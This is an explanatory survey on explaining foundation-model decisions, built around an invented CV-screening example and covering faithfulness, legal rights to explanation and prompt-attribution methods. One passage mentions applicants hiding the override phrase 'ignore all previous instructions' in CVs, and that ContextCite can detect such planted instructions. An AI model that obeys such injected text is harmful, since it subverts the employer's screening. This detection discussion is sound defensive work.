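# Explaining the decisions of foundation models, with uncertainty, fairness and distribution shift

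## What a foundation model decides, and what counts as explaining it

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then adapt or prompt for many different tasks. The best-known kind, the language model, takes in text and writes text. Multimodal models also accept pictures, sound or video and usually answer in words, while image generators and video generators turn a written instruction into a picture or a clip. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these four kinds in its survey of how such models fail in ordinary, intended use. Employers, hospitals and software firms use these models for work that affects people, and those people often want to know why a model produced the answer it did. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output or why it behaves in a particular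 way.

### From a CV to a word

In an invented example, an employer needs a payroll clerk and passes each application to a language model. The prompt contains the job advertisement, the CV and an instruction to answer "interview" or "reject" and then give a reason in one sentence. One applicant has eight years in payroll followed by fourteen months without a job. The model answers "reject" and gives the reason that the applicant lacks experience with current payroll software.

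In rough outline, getting from the CV to that first word starts with software that cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes a new list for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. What each layer computes depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the end of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an invented example, "reject" might get 0.58, "interview" 0.41, and all other tokens together 0.01.

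The next step is sampling. A small program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. If the program always picks the most likely token, this applicant gets "reject" almost every time, though large systems are not perfectly repeatable even then. If it draws in proportion to the probabilities, the same CV gets an interview about four times in ten. Most image generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left, so their output also depends on chance, through the starting noise.

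In this example, the sentence about payroll software cannot have caused the verdict, because the network generated it afterwards, with "reject" already in the text. Many current models, however, write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. That reasoning can affect the verdict, and so can an unlucky token sampled early in it.

### What the decision is when the output is free text

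The employer made the decision easy to find by forcing it into one of two words. If the instruction had been "write a paragraph assessing this candidate", no single token would be the verdict. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) consider systems whose output is essentially a whole document. They choose one characteristic of the output, such as toxicity or political leaning, and add a classifier that detects it. The generator and classifier together then act like a traditional predictive system that takes a prompt and returns a score. For the payroll job, the classifier might score each paragraph as favourable or unfavourable. This method works only as well as the classifier does (Goethals and colleagues assume a good enough one exists), and it explains only the characteristic that somebody thought to measure.

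Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start from a more technical version of the same problem. Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among parts of the prompt, and to do that they need a number that goes up or down when someone changes the prompt. Text is not a number. So they use what they call scalarizers, functions that map text to one. Where the model's probabilities are available, the natural choice is the average log probability of the original answer:

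$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

$y$ is the model's original answer, $\ell$ is its length in tokens, and $x$ is the prompt, possibly with something removed. The formula measures how likely the model still is to write the same answer, token by token, after the edit. If the answer is the single token "reject", then $\ell = 1$ and the formula gives the log probability of one label, which explanation methods for text classifiers already used. If the model returns only text, one can instead compare the new answer with the old one, for instance by how similar they are in meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these text-only measures yield explanations very close to those from log probabilities, though this depended on the model and the task, and they could make the comparison only on models with under a billion parameters.

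The choice of number determines what is being explained. The formula above is used to explain why the model wrote these exact words, a similarity measure why it wrote something with roughly this meaning, and a classifier placed after the model why the text was unfavourable. These explanations can differ for the same paragraph. A workable definition of a decision is therefore any property of the output that someone can check on every run, and an explanation is incomplete until it specifies that property.

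### Why this is harder than explaining a label

A conventional screening classifier would give this CV a single output, "reject", and would give the same output tomorrow. A model that writes a 200-token paragraph makes 200 successive choices, each depending on the ones before. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) identifies specific obstacles to explaining generated text that arise from this token-by-token process and from the way software splits text into tokens. One existing tool, PartitionSHAP, produces a separate set of scores for each output token. The reader then has 200 explanations of one paragraph, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues reasonably regard as less interpretable than one explanation of the whole.

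Many different wordings can also express the same decision. Yang and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?", whose correct answer can be written in many equivalent ways. The model's probability is spread over all of them, so the probability of any one sentence is a poor measure of how strongly the model favours Berlin. For the CV, "reject", "decline" and "not a fit for this role" are the same outcome. An edit that moves the model from one of these phrases to another changes the log probability of the original words but not the outcome for the applicant.

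Sampling is a bigger problem. A common way to explain a classifier is to look for a change to the input that flips the output. Goethals and colleagues point out that with a generator, running the identical prompt again might also flip it. An explanation therefore has to compare rates, such as whether deleting the fourteen-month gap raises the chance of "interview", and by how much. Suppose the true rates are 0.41 with the gap and 0.70 without it (invented numbers again). Twenty runs of each version would estimate each rate only to within about 20 percentage points either way, so even this 29-point difference could be hard to detect. Editing the CV and running it once shows very little about the effect of the edit.

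Editing a text's content can also change its form, which may itself affect the model's output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, collect evidence that language models respond to spacing, capitalization and punctuation, and that even removing a comma can change the output. Deleting the gap from the CV also shortens the text and shifts its layout. The employer cannot tell which of these changes affected the decision without comparison edits that alter the form but not the content.

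Limited access also makes a model's decisions hard to explain. The provider of a commercial model often keeps the weights private and may return only text, so users can't inspect activations or probabilities. Explanation is difficult even with the weights. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, a paper on medical imaging, Baxter and Germani (2026) argue that these models are too large and deep for anyone to follow their workings directly, and may be too unwieldy for older tools such as GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that drove a classifier's output. They add that users lack information about how uncertain the weights are, which some principled methods for explaining a model's uncertainty require. These obstacles are real, although the paper raises them in an argument about why researchers choose one kind of model over another and doesn't support that argument with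 an experiment.

The last difficulty is that developers build many applications on the same few models, and every application inherits the flaws of the model underneath. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", called this homogenization. Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) called such models singular points of failure. An applicant whom the model undervalues may therefore get the same result from every employer who uses it, even if the employers use differently branded products.

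Bommasani and colleagues doubted that an explanation found for one task would apply to others in general. They wrote of the "one model-many models" nature of foundation models: it was an open question whether a model uses shared internal mechanisms across tasks or behaves more like a collection of separate experts. Shared mechanisms could make explanation less work, since one explanation would cover many tasks. But if the model is closer to a collection of experts, knowing how it screens payroll clerks may reveal little about how it screens nurses.

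### Faithful, plausible, local, post hoc

The reason the model wrote, missing software experience, is plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, because it sounds like something a recruiter would say. An auditor could test it by adding a line about current payroll software to the CV and running the new version many times. If the rate of "interview" hardly changes, but jumps when the auditor deletes the fourteen-month gap, then the reason was apparently not faithful, meaning that it did not match what caused the output.

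Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stated the distinction in the form that most later work uses, and insisted on testing the two properties separately. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's performance does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to the model, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, even though none of the highlights shows what the model relied on.

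Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone with power relies on it. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A hiring manager is in a similar position, and so is a rejected applicant who may have a legal right to an explanation. Commercial pressure probably makes this worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers to make explanations more plausible, possibly making them less faithful. Two years later, Herrewijnen and colleagues still described language models' explanations of their own outputs as "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

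Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If a model rejects a good candidate for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will include that reason. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, because an explanation is far shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think nobody is likely to find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input.

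The auditor's finding concerns one applicant. Researchers call this a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example how it treats career gaps across all the CVs it receives. A local explanation does not establish a global one. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, an explanation shows that horizontal lines mattered when a model read one particular handwritten "7", and people readily conclude that the model uses horizontal lines to recognize every 7. Similarly, the gap may have counted against this applicant but make no difference when the CV also lists a well-known employer. Checking this requires examining how the model treats many CVs.

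All of this is post hoc explanation, meaning explanation of a model that was not built to be understandable. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. The employer could use a scorecard that gives two points for each year in payroll, three for a relevant certificate, and an interview at ten points or more, and the arithmetic would explain each decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for such models in high-stakes decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues conceded that the wide adoption of foundation models runs against her advice. Employers want a language model largely because it can read a free-form CV, which a scorecard cannot do.

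Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Many researchers once treated a network's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each token draws on the others, as a built-in explanation. Experiments later cast doubt on whether that explanation was faithful.

### What else can be wrong with the screening model

Even if the employer gets a faithful explanation of the rejection, the model may screen applicants poorly in ways that affect how useful the explanation is.

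A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of the applicants it calls suitable with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be suitable. A group gap is a difference between two groups in the rate of an outcome or of errors, as when the model recommends interviews for 40% of men and 30% of women (invented figures). Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on, as when an employer who tested the model on British CVs starts to recruit in India. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the name of a local college that happened to supply most of the firm's good clerks.

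A single cue can cause problems with fairness, distribution shift and uncertainty. If the model relies on the college name, it may favour whichever group attended that college. It may also make wrong decisions with high confidence in a country where nobody has heard of the college. A written reason that credits the successful candidates with "relevant training" would hide these problems from the hiring manager.

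### How these questions came together

The 2021 Stanford report already covered nearly all of these topics, in separate chapters on interpretability, robustness to distribution shift, and fairness. The interpretability chapter also discusses having models explain themselves, but treats the idea sceptically because these models excel at producing fluent, plausible text with no grounding in truth. A workshop on "reliable and responsible" foundation models followed at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and Bansal, Deng and colleagues then organized *The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* at ICML, another machine-learning conference. Several of the organizers also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues, which covers literature up to May 2025.

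That survey defines reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions such as distribution shift. It defines responsibility as the alignment of a model's behaviour with ethical principles and societal values, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. A reliable screening model picks suitable clerks, gives the same CV the same verdict each time, and keeps doing both when the applicants change. A responsible one also treats groups of applicants fairly and gives rejected applicants some way to find out why they failed.

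Yang and colleagues urge researchers to study such problems together. Their closing chapter pairs fairness with security, security with privacy, and uncertainty with alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend), and it links hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift, but it has no section on explainability. They connect explainability to the other problems only briefly, at the end of the explainability chapter. There they suggest that finding biases in training data could lead to fairer models, and that knowing how a model stores knowledge could help developers remove what is harmful or out of date. They also warn that explainability tools may fail, citing tests by Adebayo and colleagues in which some widely used methods for highlighting important parts of an image gave results that depended on neither the model nor the data. They do not ask whether an explanation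 that is faithful for one group of applicants is equally faithful for another, or whether it stays faithful once the CVs start to look different.

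## Choosing the question, the audience and the level of access

Four people might want an explanation of the rejected payroll application: the developer who built the screening tool, an auditor checking it for discrimination, the hiring manager who uses it, and the applicant. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another. They also differ in what they can examine. The developer may have the model's weights, while the applicant has only a rejection email.

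### Four people, four contrasts

The question "Why did the model reject this CV?" is incomplete, because the answer depends on what the rejection is compared with. A contrastive question specifies the comparison, for example by asking why the model chose "reject" rather than "interview", or why it rejected this CV rather than another. Suppose the applicant's CV has a fourteen-month gap, and the model selected two other candidates for interview. One had an identical CV without the gap, and the other had the same gap but also a payroll certificate. The gap explains the applicant's rejection relative to the first candidate, and her lack of a certificate explains it relative to the second, so both explanations are true of the same output.

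The developer's question might be "Why does the tool choose 'reject' rather than 'interview' for this CV, when it chooses 'interview' for the same CV in a different layout?" She wants to find a fault she can fix by changing the prompt, the training data or the weights, and she can understand a technical answer. The auditor asks "Why does the model choose 'reject' rather than 'interview' more often for women with a career gap than for men with the same gap?" He needs a global explanation, and he also needs to look for factors that the model's written reasons may never mention.

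The hiring manager wants to know why she should accept the tool's "reject" rather than read the CV herself, so she mostly needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of explainability research, allows that an explanation may not need to be faithful when the reader is only deciding whether to rely on an output. The tool's past accuracy on similar CVs might help her more than any account of its reasoning.

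The applicant asks, "Why did you reject me rather than interview me, and what would have changed that?" She may want to do better next time or to contest the decision, and these goals call for different explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful but useless in practice, for instance if it tells people to change their age or race. That is true if she wants to improve her application, but if she wants to contest the rejection, learning that a younger applicant with the same CV would have got an interview could be the most useful explanation.

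### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the person can see | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's written answers to any prompt | Counterfactual edits, run many times; attribution by deleting parts of the prompt and comparing the answers; the model's own reasons, and its chain of thought if the provider shows it |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to write each possible next token | The same edits and deletions with far fewer runs; attribution from log probabilities; checks of calibration |
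| Full weights | Activations, and gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network | Attribution from gradients; probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations; sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features that people try to name; experiments that alter an activation |
| Training data | The documents the model learned from | Searches for shortcuts and for text close to an answer; with the weights as well, attribution to individual training examples |

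Access to the model's output probabilities greatly reduces the number of runs an auditor needs. In the earlier invented example, deleting the gap raised the probability of "interview" from 0.41 to 0.70. An auditor who sees only text would need about 45 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while one who sees the probabilities can read both numbers after one run of each. If the model writes a chain of thought first, however, the sampled reasoning can change the verdict, so the auditor again needs repeated runs.

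The rows aren't strictly cumulative. Many developers release a model's weights without its training data, so an outsider can study the model's activations but can't trace its behavior to the data. More access also isn't always more useful. The applicant wants to know what would have changed the result, and an employer with text-only access can investigate that directly by editing the CV. A probe that finds a representation of "employment gap" in the activations would show that the information is present, but not that it affected the result.

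The applicant has less access than the first row describes. She sees at most one output and can't rerun the tool. The employer can rerun it, but often can't see the weights. So the people with the most reason to contest a decision depend on an explanation from someone else, who may not have full access either.

### What the research literature offers

There are many of these methods and little agreement on how to judge them. Moshkovitz and colleagues (ICML 2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% tested faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what explaining or interpreting a model means, and 11% ran a user study.

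These figures describe what papers claim, not whether the claims are true. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and if Gemini errs even one time in ten, an 11% figure could be quite wrong. The researchers also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. About half the papers claimed mainly to study models that are interpretable by construction, compared with a quarter for post hoc explanation, so the figures aren't specifically about explaining foundation models. Still, the pattern looks similar among explainability papers at ACL 2025, a conference on language processing, where about 20% claimed a user study and under 4% a formal definition.

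The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Most (70.6%) had used attribution to parts of the input, but their 24 mentions covered 16 different techniques. Just over half (52.9%) chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% chose one because of rigorous research. Almost a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and most of that group assumed they were because they matched expectations.

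This sample is small, and 70.6% of respondents were academics, while 17.6% worked in industry. Even if the sample were random, the true share behind the 44.1% could be between roughly 30% and 60%. Only three respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal, and ten had non-experts in mind as an audience, so the survey provides little evidence about explanations for rejected applicants. About three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, but Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found people were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

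Their proposed remedy includes a checklist for explainability papers, which an employer could also put to a vendor selling an explanation tool:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could some experiment show its main claim to be false?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated goal, rather than offering an appealing picture as proof?
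4. Is there a concrete real-world use, beyond a vague claim such as "helps trust"?
5. Have the researchers tested the explanations on the intended task with the people who will use them?

For the payroll tool, "explains hiring decisions" would fail the first point, but "identifies which single change to a CV most raises its chance of an interview" would pass. The second point would also be easy to meet, since anyone with text-only access could make that change and count the results. Where a full user trial isn't possible, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept an automated measure if someone has shown that it predicts how well people do on the actual task.

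They answer three objections to putting foundations first. The first is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try new ones instead of building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, not theorems about current ones. The second is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They answer that neglecting foundations is shortsighted, but they mostly assert this, and their own survey respondents did report benefits. The third is that in deep learning the methods came first and theory followed. They reply, more convincingly, that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see accuracy improve, while explainability has no comparable signal. They aren't calling for a pause on new methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

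### What the law requires employers and lenders to explain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

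For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, held that it does. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed made her look very creditworthy, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the firm should disclose, among other things, its formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers.

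The Court of Justice instead required the firm to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and could contest the outcome. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The system's complexity does not excuse the firm from explaining it. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

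The words "actually applied" make it hard for an employer to rely on the model's own written reason. The sentence about payroll software is concise and intelligible, but the model wrote it after the verdict, so the employer would need evidence that the reason is faithful, which a later section discusses. A counterfactual edit is more promising. For credit profiling, the Court thought it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The employer could similarly report how much more often the tool would have chosen "interview" without the gap. Courts need not accept this for a language model just because it may suffice for a credit score, but it addresses what the applicant needs to know.

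The GDPR may change. EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments in October 2026, and talks would start once the European Parliament had settled its own, according to The Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. An early Council draft appeared to drop a proposed rewrite of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that organizations could treat a request for access to data as excessive if they can show that it was made with abusive intent. That shouldn't affect an applicant who only wants to know why she was rejected.

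The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, published online by the European Commission, applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects a person who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit its practical impact. But the GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone, while Article 86 also covers the presumably common case where a hiring manager reads the model's recommendation and then rejects the applicant herself.

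In such a case, the model's written reason could be at most part of the explanation. It doesn't describe the tool's role, and the decision to be explained is the employer's, including whatever the manager added or ignored. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but an explanation that misstates why the applicant was rejected would hardly be meaningful.

It is less clear when applicants can use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had given for Article 86 in a consumer manual. Days earlier, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the rules for uses such as employment now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't mention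 Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on its face the article already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could plausibly argue that no applicant can invoke it before December 2027. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were in service before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so it might not cover a tool that an employer installs now and leaves unchanged.

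American law on credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific, principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually list up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. These rules wouldn't help the payroll applicant, but they would apply if a bank used the same language model to screen loan applications. The model could easily write "balances too high". But before the bank could give that as the principal reason, it would need to know that the balances counted for more than anything else in the file, and with a language model it can find that out only by experiment.

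## Tracing an output to parts of the prompt

Attribution methods can score each word, sentence or document in the prompt. For the payroll application, the sentence that mentions the gap might get a high score for "reject" and the list of hobbies a score near zero. Two valid methods can give the same sentence quite different scores, often because they measure different things.

### Fixing the target

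The employer must first decide which part of the output to explain. Most current methods use the log-probability of the model's original answer as the target. The formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues averages it over tokens, but other methods often sum it. Call this target $F(x)$ for a prompt $x$, and let $T$ be the set of token positions it covers. $T$ could be the single token "reject", one sentence of a longer assessment, or the whole assessment. Computing $F(x)$ takes one pass through the network.

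The choice of $T$ can change the result a lot. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a single sentence while keeping the earlier part of the answer in place. Suppose an assessment begins "The candidate has been out of work for fourteen months" and ends "We should not interview her". Deleting the gap from the CV may hardly affect the probability of the last sentence, because the first sentence still mentions it. If $T$ covers the whole assessment, the measured effect also includes a large fall in the probability of the first sentence.

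### Removing one part at a time

Leave-one-out deletes each part in turn and records how far the target falls:

$$\text{LOO}_i = F(x)-F(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without part $i$. Suppose another applicant's CV mentions a career gap twice. Sentence A gives the date her last contract ended, and sentence B says she wants to return to work after a year away. The employer runs the model on all four versions of the CV (the numbers are invented):

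| Sentences left in the CV | Probability of "reject" | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0 |
| A only | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| B only | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.66 | 1.2 |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and B a score of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. Each score correctly measures the effect of deleting that sentence alone. But together they add up to only half of the sentences' joint contribution of 1.2, because the gap is still clear from either sentence when the other is gone. Someone who took the 0.2 to mean that B hardly matters would underestimate both B and the gap.

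The method runs the model once for each part of the prompt and once for the original prompt. It also needs the model's probability for an answer that the user supplies, but some providers return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that take less compute, including running a smaller model in place of the one being explained, but smaller models gave less faithful scores.

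Deletion also shortens the prompt, and some methods overwrite the part instead. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything a token could have been. Their score is the log of the answer's probability given the real prompt, divided by its probability when one token is unknown:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(r\mid p)}{\sum_{p'_\mu}p(r\mid p')\,p(p'_\mu\mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

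Here $r$ is the answer, and $p'$ is the prompt with some other token $p'_\mu$ in position $\mu$. Summing over replacement tokens avoids choosing an arbitrary blank, but in principle the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. The method was tried on eight models but only seven prompts.

### Sharing the credit

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with overlap by considering every order in which the parts could arrive. Each part's score is the average amount it adds on arrival:

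$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the value of the target when only the parts in $S$ are present. Two sentences, A and B, can be added in two orders. A adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after B, so its score is the average, 0.7. B adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after A, so its score is 0.5. The scores now add up to 1.2.

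The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the prompt's parts, which is about a trillion runs for a prompt of 40 sentences. Practical versions such as SHAP therefore sample subsets or approximate the result. They need the same access to the model as leave-one-out.

ContextCite also tests combinations, but far fewer of them. It makes random versions of the context in which each sentence has an even chance of surviving, and records the probability of the original statement for each version. It then fits a linear model:

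$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, Lasso, penalizes nonzero weights and so sets most of them to zero. That suits the problem, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one of their examples, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98 deletions.

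The ContextCite experiments used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 versions of the prompt, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, which could help an employer detect CVs in which applicants have hidden "ignore all previous instructions". Because ContextCite estimates which sentences caused a statement, whether or not they support it, it can identify a sentence that the model misinterpreted.

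A sum of weights can't represent overlap, though. Fitted to the four versions in the table (without the Lasso penalty, and using log-probabilities directly), a linear model gives A and B weights of 0.7 and 0.5, but it predicts a rise of 1.35 when both are present, instead of 1.2. ContextCite also isn't the best method on every test. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares it with AttriBoT on Qwen3-8B, using questions about Wikipedia articles. Removing AttriBoT's top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by about 100, compared with 62 for ContextCite's. ContextCite was slightly better at predicting the effect of random removals. Trinh and colleagues point out that each method did better on the test that most resembled its own calculation.

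### Using the weights

With access to the weights, one can avoid rerunning the model for every sentence. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the target responds to a tiny change in those numbers. Integrated gradients add up these responses along a straight path from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

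To see why the path matters, suppose the target were $a+0.8b-0.6ab$, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 (sentence absent) to 1 (present). This formula reproduces all four values in the table. At the full CV, the slopes for A and B are 0.4 and 0.2, the leave-one-out scores. Averaged along the path, they are 0.7 and 0.5, the Shapley values. In a real network, the slopes may not match these scores, partly because a point halfway along the path is a blend of embeddings that corresponds to no actual words.

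Software approximates the integral in steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) used 20 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

Attention weights are cheaper still, since the network computes them anyway. When it processes position $t$, each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) gives every earlier token $j$ a weight:

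$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

$q_t$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the head computes for tokens $t$ and $j$. A common score for a sentence averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over the sentence's tokens. The weights are never negative, so this score can't distinguish a sentence that favoured "reject" from one that counted against it.

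| Method | Cost for a prompt of 40 sentences | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward passes | Probability of a supplied answer |
| Exact Shapley values | About a trillion forward passes | Probability of a supplied answer |
| ContextCite | Typically 32 to 256 forward passes | Probability of a supplied answer |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 forward and backward passes | Weights |
| Attention | One forward pass | Attention weights, so in practice the model's weights |

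### Whether attention explains anything

In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on how one defines and tests an explanation, as Shilpika and colleagues recount.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) compares several methods of ranking the tokens in a prompt. For each ranking, it measures the effect of blanking out the top-ranked tokens and the effect of blanking out all the others, then combines the two into one score. On reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3.1-8B, average attention scored 72.4, integrated gradients 61.6, the plain gradient −3.3 and a random ranking 1.8. Attention also beat integrated gradients on the other two datasets,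 though only by 11.5 to 11.1 on film reviews. But a popular refinement that combines attention across layers scored 28.9 on the reading questions. The paper's own method, which traces the target backward through both attention and the rest of the network, did best on all three datasets.

The result also depends on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. So attention seems to carry some information about which words mattered. It gives a first guess with little compute, but someone needs to check that guess by deletion on the particular model.

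### Following the influence through a chain of thought

A chain of thought makes attribution harder because the prompt can affect the answer through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz criticize methods that add up only the direct influence of the prompt on the output. Their alternative, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then sums over all the routes from the prompt to the answer. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences and $I$ the identity matrix, the total influence is:

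$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

In an invented example, 0.2 of the influence on "reject" comes directly from the gap sentence, 0.1 from the job advertisement, and 0.7 from a reasoning step, "Her skills may be out of date". Of the influence on that step, 0.9 comes from the gap sentence and 0.1 from the advertisement. The gap sentence's total share is therefore 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83. A method that measured only direct influence would have given it 0.2.

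Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved coverage of the sentences needed for the answer in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. However, their measure counts a needed sentence as covered only if its share of the credit is fairly close to an equal share, so it favors spreading credit evenly even when the model relied on some sentences more than others. The gains in deletion tests were smaller (11% and 16% on average) but appeared in all 80 comparisons in their main results.

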